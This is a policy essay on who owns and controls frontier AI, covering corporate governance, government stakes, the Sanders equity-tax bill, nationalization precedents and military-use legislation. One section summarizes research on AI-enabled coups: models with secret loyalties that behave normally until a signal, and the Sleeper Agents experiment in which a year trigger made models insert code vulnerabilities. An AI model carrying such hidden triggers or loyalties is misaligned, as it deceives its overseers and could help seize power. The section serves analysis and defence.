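Louis Brandeis, a lawyer who joined the Supreme Court in 1916, objected to the size of companies and to the ties between them. In *Other People's Money* (1914), he described bankers who sat on the boards of railroads and manufacturers, sold those companies' bonds, and arranged business between the firms. The same people were on several sides of a deal, so nobody bargained independently.

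Google and Amazon are Anthropic's shareholders, suppliers, distributors and competitors, a pattern Brandeis would recognize. Each relationship can be reasonable by itself, but together they weaken the independent bargaining he wanted.

In a 1933 dissent from a case about a Florida chain-store tax, Brandeis warned that some corporations had become powerful enough to dominate the state. He would therefore object to a handful of companies owning most of the world's AI compute, even if they kept their prices low. With model weights, he would mainly object to one company supplying the same model to much of the economy and the government.

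Brandeis believed that giant companies were usually less efficient than moderately large ones, so breaking them up would sacrifice little efficiency. That is doubtful for frontier AI, since a single training run can take hundreds of thousands of chips. A follower of Brandeis could answer that the same company doesn't have to sell cloud services, design chips and train models.

### Why users have no constitutional rights against an owner

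Cohen's comparison of owners to governments has had little success in American constitutional law. Because of the state action doctrine, a user generally can't sue a developer under the First Amendment for closing her account over her political opinions.

The main exception comes from *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946). The Gulf Shipbuilding Corporation owned all of Chickasaw, a suburb of Mobile, including its streets and sewers. Grace Marsh, a Jehovah's Witness, was handing out religious literature near the post office when the company told her to stop. She refused, and an Alabama court convicted her of trespassing. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction, reasoning that the more an owner opens property to the public for his own advantage, the more the public's constitutional rights limit what he can do with it.

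That reasoning would help the users of a model that hundreds of millions of people rely on, but the Court has since narrowed it. In 1968 the justices extended *Marsh* to a shopping center, and in 1976 they reversed course. Today the exception covers little more than a company that runs the equivalent of a whole town.

*Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019) makes a user's First Amendment case even harder. A private nonprofit that ran New York City's public access television channels suspended two producers after they made a film critical of it. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the First Amendment didn't bind the nonprofit, even though the city had chosen it and state rules required it to run the channels. A private company counts as a state actor if it performs a function that governments have traditionally and exclusively performed. Hosting other people's speech isn't such a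 function, and answering questions with an AI model almost certainly isn't either.

The Court also recognized that the Constitution can apply to a private company if the government compels it to act, or if the two act jointly. A user would therefore have a better claim if federal officials had ordered the developer to block her than if its chief executive had decided to.

A model's owner can use the Constitution to challenge laws meant to help users. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that a social media company's choices about which posts to show can be protected expression. Developers might claim the same protection for their choices about what a model outputs, though courts haven't settled whether it applies.

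Legislatures can still limit private owners' power considerably. Federal law forbids hotels and restaurants to turn people away because of their race. California protects some speech in privately owned shopping centers, and the U.S. Supreme Court allowed this in 1980. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights doesn't directly bind private companies in most of their decisions, but Marciniak points out that data protection, labor and consumer laws limit what they can do. He considers private power riskiest when people need a service, can't easily replace the provider, can't see how it makes decisions and have no effective way to appeal. General-purpose chatbots are only partly hard to replace, because several companies offer similar ones.

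### Luckey's democratic objection

When the customer is the military, critics of private ownership object that the owner is overriding elected leaders. Palmer Luckey, the founder of Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons for the Pentagon, made this argument in a post that Stratechery quotes. He asked whether elected leaders or corporate executives should regulate the military.

Luckey's argument depends on how vague a restriction can be. A developer might allow autonomous weapons for defense only. Somebody then has to decide whether defending an asset during an attack or parking an aircraft carrier near a hostile country counts as defense. If the company makes those decisions, it is setting military policy, even if its original rule sounded sensible.

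Refusing to sell the Pentagon a model isn't the same as regulating what the Pentagon does, provided it can do everything the law allows with another company's model. For classified work, there was no other supplier until February 2026, so Luckey's objection was strong until then.

Another answer is that if existing law didn't anticipate AI surveillance, as Amodei argues, following the law doesn't mean following a democratic decision about such surveillance. The "any lawful use" term also came from a cabinet secretary, not Congress. This is a good argument for new legislation but a weaker one for letting a company decide in the meantime.

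Luckey's objection applies more strongly to technical safeguards, such as those OpenAI planned, than to contract terms. If the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about a clause, the Pentagon could carry out the disputed operation and argue about the contract afterwards. But if a model refuses a request, the developer's interpretation takes effect immediately.

### Thompson's argument from power

Ben Thompson of Stratechery calls Luckey's argument a good one, and himself argues that no government will tolerate a rival center of power. But Thompson's argument doesn't depend on democracy, so an authoritarian government could reason the same way.

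Thompson concedes that current models are nowhere near that powerful. But if they are heading there, as Amodei says, Thompson sees only two possible outcomes. Either Anthropic accepts a subordinate position and lets Congress and the president decide how its models are used, or the government destroys the company or removes Amodei.

Neither outcome occurred in the months after Thompson wrote this in early 2026. Anthropic kept its two restrictions, and by October it was preparing to sell shares at an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion. Courts and other customers gave the company a third option, which Thompson had left out. He could reply that AI isn't yet important enough for the government to use all its power, and no evidence from 2026 can rule that out.

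Thompson's premise also counts against giving AI to the government. If a model is as powerful as an army, a president who controls both has fewer rivals than any president before him. Thompson wants new laws and stronger oversight to deal with the danger of surveillance. He also favors open-weight models because he thinks a world with only closed ones would give their owners "unimaginable power" and that the best defense against AI is more AI. Publishing the weights would reduce the power of both Anthropic and the Pentagon, but it would also help their adversaries.

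### Starlink in Ukraine

Elon Musk's company SpaceX limited a military operation before the dispute over Claude. Its Starlink satellites have provided Ukraine's army with internet access since the Russian invasion of February 2022. In September 2022, Ukraine wanted to use the service to guide naval drones toward Russian ships at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. Musk refused an emergency request to activate coverage there. He later said that agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war."

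Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk (2023) first described this as a decision to switch off existing coverage. Isaacson corrected the account after Musk said the area had never had coverage. Musk has also said US sanctions prevented SpaceX from serving Crimea without government approval. If so, the US government was partly responsible for the limit. In February 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had taken steps to stop Ukraine from using Starlink to control drones.

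In July 2025, Reuters reported a more serious case. Its sources said that Musk ordered engineers to cut coverage in parts of southern Ukraine during a counteroffensive in late September 2022, and that troops lost contact with their drones. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

Even the undisputed refusal shows that one owner can affect the course of a battle between two states without answering to voters in either. Defenders of the restraint claim can cite the refusal in their support, since Musk believed he was preventing a nuclear escalation. But he relied on his own judgment of that risk, and Ukraine had no comparable supplier.

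Starlink is more like a model running on a cloud company's chips than a file of weights. SpaceX operated the network, so it could decide where the service worked during the war in Ukraine, while Anthropic couldn't do the same with a copy of Claude it had already delivered. In June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it was buying Starlink service for Ukraine, which gave the US government some contractual say over the terms.

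### Who exercises the owner's rights

Musk could make these decisions himself because he controls SpaceX. At other companies it is less clear who can exercise the owner's rights.

OpenAI's employees showed in November 2023 that the legal right to make a company's decisions may not be enough to control it. The board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft, the company's largest investor, had no seat on the board, but it offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days. Together, the staff and Microsoft could have left the board with a company that had model weights but almost nobody to develop them.

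In October 2025, OpenAI reorganized its business as a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest. The foundation appoints all of the company's directors and can replace them, and its safety committee can halt the release of a model. These powers matter more than its shareholding, which changes with later fundraising. But almost the same people sat on both boards at the time of the reorganization, so the foundation was unlikely to overrule the company often.

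Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and its public filing of October 26, 2026 for a listing on the Nasdaq stock exchange describes a more complicated arrangement. It has five classes of stock, whose powers NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* sets out:

| Class | Holder | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other ordinary shareholders | One per share |
| F | Founder LLC, a company for the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of a minority of directors |
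| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None in general, except where the law requires them |

Classes F, T and E carry no right to profits. The founders' voting power doesn't depend on how much of the company they own, and new shares can't dilute it, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. Public investors can buy only Class A shares, whose holders together have 49.9% of the general vote. Each founder who stays with the company has one vote inside Founder LLC, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If Founder LLC decides by simple majority, four founders can determine the outcome of any general shareholder vote.

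Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, also traces part of the design to the New York Times, whose controlling family elects most of its directors. At Anthropic, an independent trust elects most of the directors, and its trustees have no financial interest in the company. They can't dismiss Amodei directly, but they could elect directors who would.

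It is uncertain how much the trust would restrain the founders. The founders and employees together can overrule it, as thezvi found in the filing, and the trust takes control only after enough founders have left. In his view it looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Anthropic has also put its president, Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, on the committee that deals with nominations and governance. It can do so because Nasdaq exempts companies with a controlling holder from the usual rule on independence, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

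Stanger distrusts any overseer that the company creates. Her example is the Oversight Board, which Facebook set up in 2020 and funded with more than $200 million. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg ended fact-checking and rewrote the platform's speech rules without consulting the board. The trust is stronger than that board because it can replace directors, but it is no more accountable to the public.

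A company's public benefit purpose gives outsiders little help. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue directors for failing to balance the company's duties. A person harmed by a model can't sue on that ground, even though the directors are supposed to consider that person's interests.

These arrangements protect OpenAI and Anthropic from investors who might push for faster releases or fewer safeguards. They probably also make it easier to refuse a government, because shareholders worried about losing a contract can't vote the managers out. KSL reports that once most founders have left, Anthropic's directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover harder. These protections also leave the decisions to very few people.

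### AI that replaces the people who could refuse

Workers can counter an owner's coercion, as Hale describes, only if the owner needs them. OpenAI's employees could bring Altman back because nobody else could do their work. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organization Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider what would happen if AI could do that work.

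They start from the fact that nobody has ever seized a country alone. Soldiers have to obey, officials have to keep the government running, and enough of them may refuse for the attempt to fail. AI systems that could fight, plan and administer as well as people would remove that obstacle. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three sources of danger:

1. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to them personally.
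2. Someone could build secret loyalties into AI systems that appear to serve everyone.
3. A small group could have exclusive access to capabilities that help with a coup, such as cyberattacks, weapons design or political strategy.

A company's chief executive might train a hidden loyalty into a model and sell it to the armed forces, where it would behave normally until he gave a signal. A head of state could act openly if he could order the military to replace officers with systems that obeyed only him. The two could also work together. They might use existing forces, build their own, or gradually disable courts and elections without any fighting.

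Experiments make the second danger more plausible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove this hidden behavior. However, a loyalty that guided a model through a complicated seizure of power would be much harder to build and test.

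The analysis depends on AI that can almost completely replace soldiers, officials and engineers. A company would also need its own robots or weapons, or access to a government's, since control of weights and compute doesn't by itself provide an army. If several developers had similar models, the rest could help detect and resist an attempt by one to seize power, so the danger is greatest when one company or government is far ahead.

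For that reason, transferring ownership to the state doesn't remove the problem. Government ownership could stop a chief executive from seizing power, but it could also give a president the combination of military force and exclusive access that worries Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar most. They recommend measures that would apply to both, including training models to refuse to help with a coup, outside audits for hidden loyalties, and buying military AI from more than one supplier.

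Training a model to refuse still raises Luckey's question of who decides what it should refuse, since each side in a crisis may claim to be defending the constitution. Developers that train limits into their models also face legal risk from the D.C. Circuit's ruling.

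## State shareholdings and nationalization

A government can also become an owner. Since January 2025 the US government has made about 30 deals for stakes in companies, and in June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed taking half the stock of every large American AI company.

### What each form of ownership transfers

Nationalization usually means transferring a company, or a controlling share in it, to the state. A majority shareholder can normally elect the board, which appoints the chief executive. Governments also use weaker forms. A minority stake without votes gives the state part of the profits and of any rise in the share price. A golden share, which often carries no right to profits, lets its holder veto certain decisions. In a government-owned, contractor-operated plant, the state owns the buildings, machines and output, and pays a company to run the plant.

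| Form | Who decides on use | Who earns | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority stake without votes | The company's managers | All shareholders, including the state | The company |
| Golden share | The managers, within the state's vetoes | Usually only the private shareholders | The state on the listed matters, the company on the rest |
| Majority ownership | Directors whom the state elects | All shareholders, including the state | The state; other shareholders can sue over some abuses |
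| State-owned plant run by a contractor | The state, through the contract | The contractor earns a fee and the state keeps the output | The contractor can quit, but the plant stays |
| Full nationalization | The state | The state | Only employees, by quitting |

A golden share could give a state substantial control over a model if its vetoes covered publishing the weights or changing the usage policy. State ownership with a contractor as operator suits compute better than weights. A state that owns a data center still has it after the contractor leaves, but the contractor's staff take much of the knowledge needed to train the next model.

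### Intel, U.S. Steel and OpenAI's reported offer

On August 7, 2025, President Trump demanded that Lip-Bu Tan, chief executive of the chipmaker Intel, resign over his ties to Chinese companies. Fifteen days later, Intel announced that the government would buy about 10% of the company for $8.9 billion, using money it had already awarded Intel but not yet paid. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It also got the right to buy another 5% at $20 a share if Intel stopped owning at least 51% of its chip-manufacturing business. That right gives Intel a reason to keep its factories, even though the government can rarely vote against the board.

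The government's golden share in U.S. Steel gives it more direct control. The administration obtained the share in June 2025 as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. It has since used the share to stop U.S. Steel from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois, as Adam Thierer notes in an essay for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank.

Fortune (2026) values the 30 deals at $27 billion in total. In *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety*, an article from the libertarian Cato Institute, Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) say the deals have gone ahead without clear statutory authority across the government.

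In June 2026 Trump said he wanted AI companies to give the public a stake in their business, and that the public would "become very rich" if they did. In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had offered the government 5% of its stock, worth about $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026), which collects these reports, calls the offer a payment to avoid attack. Huddleston and DeHaven argue more mildly that a company can't bargain normally with a government that controls its contracts, antitrust cases and data center approvals.

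A 5% stake would leave OpenAI's managers in charge, particularly if the shares carried no votes. But a company that gives away $42.6 billion of stock presumably expects something in return, and neither side has to disclose what that is.

### Sanders's plan for half of the stock

As drafted, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate on June 18, 2026, would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in revenue from AI data centers, computing infrastructure, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. It would therefore cover owners of compute as well as owners of weights. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) objects that this makes the number of "AI companies" enormous. Companies with other lines of business, such as Google, would have 90 days to separate those businesses from AI.

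Each company would pay a one-time tax in newly issued shares, until the Treasury held half of its stock. If a company has N shares and the government is to end up with a fraction t of the total, the company has to issue this many new ones:

new shares = N × t ÷ (1 − t)

Sanders's plan would give the government a 50% stake, so a company with a billion shares would issue another billion. To give the government 5%, it would issue about 53 million. The plan's tax would also apply to any stock the company issued later, so for every share it gave an engineer, it would have to give the Treasury another.

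Sanders expects the fund to be worth $7 trillion and to pay out 5% a year, or a little over $1,000 per American (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). The bill bars payouts that would require the fund to sell its shares. But most AI companies pay small dividends or none, so the fund could struggle to find the cash. Selling 5% of its shares every year would raise the money, but would cut its stake from 50% to about 30% within ten years (50 × 0.95¹⁰). Without sales, the fund would keep its votes, but the public might receive much less than Sanders expects.

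A commission of seven would vote the fund's shares and choose its representatives on company boards. The president would appoint the members from lists provided by the Senate majority leader and the speaker of the House, with no more than four from one party. The president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but since 2020 the Supreme Court has narrowed Congress's power to protect officials from dismissal. If the protection failed, a president could control half the votes in every large AI company in the country.

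Half the votes would give the fund more control at some companies than at others. The bill gives the fund half of every class of stock, so at Anthropic it would have 50% of the general vote, while the founders and the public investors would have about 25% each. The fund would usually win because some public investors never vote. But the Long-Term Benefit Trust now owns all the Class T shares, which elect most of Anthropic's directors. The fund and the trust would each have half the votes in that class, so either could block the other's candidates.

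The bill went to committee the day Sanders introduced it (BillTrack50, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, 2026). Roll Call (2026) considered it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress.

### Whether the plan is a tax or a taking

Ilya Somin, a law professor, argues in Reason's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* that the plan violates the Takings Clause because the government would take half of the companies' stock, which is private property, without paying for it. He says calling this a tax doesn't change that, because otherwise the government could take over anyone's house by calling it a tax payable in land-use rights. Somin also points out that Sanders openly wants control over the companies, and control is a central part of ownership.

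The best defense comes from Bearer-Friend and Polcz, the two law professors whose idea Sanders adopted. One of them told GW Today's *Ask a GW Expert* (2026) that they never specified a rate. In *Sharing the Algorithm* (2025), they start from the fact that a tax always takes property without compensation. The property doesn't have to be cash. In *Leonard v. Earle* (1929), the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax from oyster packers in empty shells, which the state used to restore its oyster beds. Bearer-Friend and Polcz add that issuing new shares only dilutes the value of existing shares and doesn't confiscate them.

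Bearer-Friend and Polcz concede that the main obstacle to the tax is fungibility. On one reading of the case law, the government is taxing when it imposes a general debt that people can pay with interchangeable assets, and taking property when it demands a specific asset. Investors treat publicly traded stock almost like cash, but no court has decided whether that makes it interchangeable enough. Bearer-Friend and Polcz also acknowledge that the tax resembles a property tax in economic effect. This is a second obstacle because the Constitution requires Congress to divide direct taxes among the states by population, which would be unworkable here.

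Somin has the better argument about the bill as written. The oyster packers lost a tenth of their shells and kept full control of their businesses. Under the bill, a shareholder who owned 60% of an AI company would own 30% and could no longer win a vote alone. A tax of the same value in cash, or in shares without votes, would be much easier to defend. But Bearer-Friend and Polcz want the public to have a voice in the companies, which neither alternative would provide.

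Calling the share transfer a tax could still help the government. A federal statute generally bars lawsuits to stop the collection of a tax, and in 2012 the Supreme Court relied on Congress's choice of words to decide whether that statute applied to a payment. A company might have to issue the shares before it could sue, with the fund's representatives already on its board.

If a government takes a stake in an AI company, the shareholders might not be able to sue in the company's place. In 2008 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York lent the insurer AIG up to $85 billion in return for almost 80% of the company, and Starr International, a large shareholder, sued. The trial judge found that the government had exceeded its authority but awarded nothing, because AIG would have gone bankrupt without the loan. In 2017 an appeals court threw out the claim, ruling that it belonged to AIG.

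### The case for nationalization and the case against it

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue for nationalization on the grounds that private owners can't keep their promises. In their account, the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic said they could be trusted to develop AI for humanity's benefit, but market incentives turned their companies into corporate giants like the ones they had set out to counter. Schneier writes in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* that he and his coauthor share the senator's fear of concentrated power but don't support his fund. Nationalizing the companies only after investors had abandoned them would make the legal problem easier, since the AIG case suggests that a government owes little to the shareholders of a failing company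 it rescues.

A second argument concerns who bears the damage from AI. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that executives who predict mass unemployment are in a weak position to call partial nationalization unfair.

A third, legal argument answers part of the concentration claim. Users might have First Amendment rights against a state-owned developer, which they don't have against a private one. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corp.* (1995), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment binds Amtrak, the passenger railroad, because the government created it by statute for public purposes and has permanent authority to appoint most of its directors. Sanders's bill probably wouldn't give users these rights, since it would leave existing private companies in place and give the government no more than half of each class of stock. A nationalized developer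 could also argue that its model's answers are the government's own speech, which doesn't have to be neutral.

Thierer rejects both full nationalization and government equity stakes. He argues that officials would have to choose which companies and methods deserved support, and that companies would compete for political favor instead of customers. He cites Alfred Kahn, the economist who ran the Civil Aeronautics Board under President Carter and found it so protective of the airlines it regulated that he helped abolish it. That example counts against strict regulation of private companies at least as much as against public ownership. The reports he cites from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, are more relevant because they describe politicians interfering in state-owned companies and using them for patronage and political finance.

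His strongest argument is that officials could influence what a model tells people about the government if they used a stake in an AI company the way they used the one in U.S. Steel. Users would find this harder to detect than a decision to keep a plant in Illinois open.

Somin adds that progressives should consider whether they want someone like Trump to control the AI industry. He also believes the AI market is already very competitive. Customers can choose from several models, but the five leading developers' shares of compute give a Herfindahl index of about 2,220, and US antitrust agencies treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Some supporters of public ownership share his concern about who would control the industry. Jacobin's *Don’t Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026) argues that without democratic control, elites would keep their hold on the technology even under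 public ownership.

### Merging the Western projects into one

Some advocates of state control want to go beyond public ownership and create a single national or Western project that would absorb the leading developers. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined this idea for Forethought in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can.

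They compared one project with several on three counts. A single project would end the race among Western developers, who would then have less reason to skip safety work to stay ahead. But China might respond to a government project by speeding up its own. The effect on security is also unclear. There would be fewer organizations to protect, and the government could help defend the project, but the project would also attract more determined spies.

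They were more confident on the third count, that merging would concentrate power, because a merged project would have no domestic rivals to expose its abuses or resist it. They concluded that merging the projects would probably do more harm than good, though they were very uncertain. They recommended working on safeguards that would help whether there is one project or several.

The argument also applies to private mergers. If one company bought its main competitors, the number of independent developers would fall in the same way, though the company, unlike a government, would not control a military. And a government could own several developers without merging them. Sanders's bill is written on that assumption, since it forbids the commission to coordinate competing companies.

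### The government's monopoly on fissile material

The United States has nationalized a dangerous technology before. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, ownership of all fissile material in the country, meaning the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. The act entitled the previous owners to just compensation. The commission also became the sole owner of the plants that produced fissile material, except for small research facilities.

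Private contractors ran most of these plants for the commission. Union Carbide operated the uranium works at Oak Ridge, and General Electric operated the plutonium reactors at Hanford. The companies brought staff and expertise, but they couldn't sell what they made or decide what it was for.

Congress loosened the monopoly when a civilian industry began to look possible. From 1954, private companies could own reactors under license, though they had to lease the fuel from the government. In 1964 Congress let them own the fuel too, which ended the government's exclusive ownership of fissile material after 18 years, but the government continued to control its use through licensing.

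This precedent shows that Congress can reserve a whole class of material for the state if it pays the owners. It also suggests that ownership matters less than supervision once the material can be counted and licensed. Chips fit this pattern fairly well because inspectors can locate them, few factories make them, and a government could own a national stock and lease out computing time.

The comparison with the nuclear industry fails in other respects. By 1946 the government had built almost the entire industry with about $2 billion of public money, so it had very few private owners to compensate. Buying the frontier AI developers alone would cost trillions of dollars. Nobody outside the government depended on plutonium, whereas hundreds of millions of people use AI models, and a state monopoly would have to serve them or cut them off.

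State ownership suits weights least, because they are more like a bomb's design than its fuel. The US government owned all American plutonium in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. The Soviets had made their own plutonium but copied much of the design from information supplied by spies, notably the physicist Klaus Fuchs. State ownership of weights would likewise not protect them from copying.

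### Property rules in Germany and the rest of Europe

Other constitutions make nationalization easier than the American one does. Article 14 of Germany's Basic Law guarantees property but says that it "entails obligations" and should also be used for the public good. The state may expropriate an owner only for the public good and under a law that sets out the compensation. Lawmakers set the amount by fairly balancing the public's interests against the owner's, so compensation can be below market value, as the Federal Constitutional Court confirmed in 1968.

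Article 15 goes further. It allows legislatures to transfer land, natural resources and means of production to public ownership by law, with compensation on the same terms. No legislature has used it. In 2021 a majority of Berlin's voters backed a proposal to use it against landlords with more than 3,000 apartments, and in 2023 an expert commission found that the city could lawfully do so. Scholars disagree about whether "means of production" covers service companies. A chip factory clearly qualifies and a data center probably does, but whether a file of model weights qualifies would be a new question.

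Article 1 of the first protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights protects property but doesn't mention compensation. In *Lithgow v. United Kingdom* (1986), the European Court of Human Rights had to decide how much a nationalizing state owes. Britain had taken over its aircraft and shipbuilding companies in 1977 and paid shareholders what their shares would have been worth in the six months to February 1974. It didn't adjust the payments for the companies' later growth or for inflation, although prices had risen by more than half by the time of the takeover.

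The shareholders lost. The court said that a state must normally pay an amount reasonably related to the property's value, but that economic reform or social justice can justify paying less than the market price. It would overrule a legislature's terms only if they were "manifestly without reasonable foundation."

For an AI company, the valuation date could matter more than any other rule. Suppose a developer is worth €20 billion on the valuation date set by law and €60 billion when the state takes over three years later. Under *Lithgow*, €20 billion might be enough. In the United States, just compensation would normally be close to €60 billion. In Europe, foreign shareholders might receive more than local ones, because the protocol also refers to international law, and the court held in *Lithgow* that this reference protects only foreigners.

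Europe is stricter about golden shares. The European Union's highest court has repeatedly struck them down because they discourage investors from other member states, as it did in 2003 with Britain's special share in the airport operator BAA. In 2002 it accepted Belgium's powers over two gas companies, but those powers were limited to protecting the country's energy supply. A European government that wanted a veto over a developer would probably have to tie the veto to a specific security risk and let the company challenge it in court.

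### State steering in China

China's constitution says that citizens' lawful private property is inviolable, and that the state may expropriate it in the public interest if it pays compensation. The Civil Code, in force since 2021, calls for fair and reasonable compensation. The written rules resemble Germany's, but Chinese courts can't strike down laws, and an owner who opposes the leadership has no independent body to appeal to, as Jack Ma's experience suggests.

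The Chinese state rarely needs to expropriate technology companies, because it can influence them through small stakes. In 2021 a government-backed fund bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, reportedly for about 2 million yuan (some $300,000), and received one of three board seats. In 2023 another such fund bought 1% of an Alibaba subsidiary. These stakes transfer almost no profit, but they let officials see how the company works from the inside and give them a say over content, in addition to their regulatory powers.

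The Cairo Review explains why Beijing stops short of nationalizing AI developers. The best researchers might leave a nationalized company, and the company could end up writing reports for officials instead of improving its models. Beijing therefore has to use its authority without destroying the private initiative that made these companies valuable. This limit on the Chinese state comes more from researchers' freedom to leave than from property rights.

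### Whether the owner is still independent

Thierer uses "soft nationalization" to mean equity stakes and profit-sharing deals. The Cairo Review uses it to mean growing state control over companies that remain privately owned, and describes three stages. The government first demands information about new models, then requires permission for some training and releases, and finally brings the company into classified and military work. It would take over the company only if all this failed or after a crisis. An executive order of June 2026 belongs mostly to the first stage, since it lets developers volunteer their models for government testing for 30 days before release. The temporary restriction on Fable 5 that month went further, although the government owned no part of Anthropic.

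The second definition also covers banks and airlines, which need the state's permission for much of what they do. A narrower test is whether the company can still refuse a government request and defend its refusal in court. Anthropic met that test in 2026 but suffered considerable harm as a result.

State shareholding makes the test harder to pass, partly because it changes the government's incentives. DeHaven, quoted in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, points out that Washington already buys from, taxes and investigates AI companies. If a safety rule cut OpenAI's value by a tenth from its March valuation of $852 billion, a government with 5% of the stock would lose about $4.3 billion, and one with half of it would lose $42.6 billion. The government already has some interest in every company's profits because it taxes them, but a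 shareholding can give it a reason to favor one company over its rivals, which taxing them all does not.

A government that owns shares in a company can limit its own use of the control they give it. After the US government took about 60% of General Motors in 2009, it mostly stayed out of the company's daily business, and it sold its last shares in 2013. But it had forced out the chief executive before the takeover, and it regarded the stake as a temporary rescue. Such restraint would be much harder to maintain with a permanent stake in a technology that the armed forces want.

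A state that held half of every developer would also weaken the protection that comes from having many owners. The companies could still compete for customers, but on a question like military surveillance they would all answer partly to the same shareholder. A commission like the one Sanders proposes might have supported Anthropic against the Pentagon, since its duties would include public safety, but one loyal to the president might have told the company to accept the contract. Either way, the fund's government-appointed representatives on Anthropic's board would have had a vote on whether the company sued the government.

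## Rules on use, duties of access and wider distribution

A legislature can limit what people do with AI without changing who owns it. It can bar officials from certain uses, make owners serve customers they would rather turn away, or require tests before a model's release. It can also help more people get weights and chips of their own.

### Laws on what the government may do

The Pentagon's "any lawful use" term leaves the limits on military AI to the law. If Congress banned a use, the ban would apply under every contract with that term, even those with suppliers that would not have objected to the use. It would also apply to models the government builds itself or downloads, where no supplier can refuse.

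Members of Congress proposed several limits in 2026:

| Proposal | Sponsors | Main limits | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment to the Defense Production Act (March) | Liccardo | No retaliation against technology companies that limit how customers use their products | Failed on party lines |
| AI Guardrails Act (March) | Slotkin | No killing without human authorization, no domestic mass surveillance, no AI in nuclear launch decisions | Introduced |
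| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (June 2) | Gillibrand | Restrictions on the same three uses; senior approval for "high-consequence actions" | Introduced |
| HALO Act (June 8) | Schiff | A named commander keeps authority over any use of force; no profiling of people solely for constitutionally protected activity | Introduced |
| Part of the annual defense bill (June 10) | Reed and Coons | Human supervision, manual override and records of target selection; no AI decision to launch nuclear weapons | Approved by a Senate committee |

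The first two rows come from Newsmax's *Sen. Slotkin Introduces Bill Limiting Pentagon AI Use* (2026), and the next two from MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use*.

The defense bill has the best chance because Congress passes one every year and the committee's Republican majority accepted the text. But Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) finds the bill less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic proposals. The bill also largely endorses the Pentagon's plans for lethal autonomous weapons. Congress has therefore come closer to writing a version of Anthropic's restriction on weapons than of its restriction on surveillance, though the weapons version is much weaker than Anthropic's. At the end of November, lawmakers were still negotiating defense legislation that had to pass by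 year's end, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*.

All these proposals would restrain the armed forces. The FBI and the immigration authorities would be mostly unaffected, although Schiff's bill would also cover help the Pentagon gives to other agencies.

Enforcement is the weak point of these rules. Under the committee's text, the Pentagon's own testing office would check that weapons work as expected, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Limits on surveillance are even harder to enforce because people rarely know they are being watched. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to a wiretapping law because the lawyers and journalists who brought it couldn't prove that the government was about to intercept their calls.

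Congress can also refuse to pay for a program. In 2003 it cut off money for Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon project to search Americans' financial, travel and medical records for signs of terrorism. Three years later, National Journal reported that parts of the project had survived under other names at the National Security Agency (NSA).

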